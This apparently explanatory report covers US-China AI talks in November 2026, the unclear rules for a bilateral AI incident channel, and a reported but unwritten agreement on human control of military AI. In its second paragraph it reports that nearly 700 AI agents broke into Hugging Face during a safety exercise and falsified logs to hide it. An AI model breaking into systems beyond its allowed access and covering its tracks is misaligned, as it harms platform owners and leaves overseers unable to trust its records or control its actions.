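As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise a government might not know about the incidents it was supposed to pass on.

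A working channel could prevent some false alarms. In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. If they had broken into a Chinese data centre instead, Beijing could easily have taken it for sabotage. A prompt American warning might have helped, if Beijing believed it. But the channel is for incidents, and nothing announced so far would require either country to tell the other that it was close to a breakthrough.

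Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says that Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. In 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

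Bessent added that the agreement would not affect the competition for supremacy, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. The two aims may conflict. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries do. A promise to wait for a human is easy to keep when decisions take days, but if an hour's delay could lose a war, each government would have a reason to break the promise and to suspect that the other already had.
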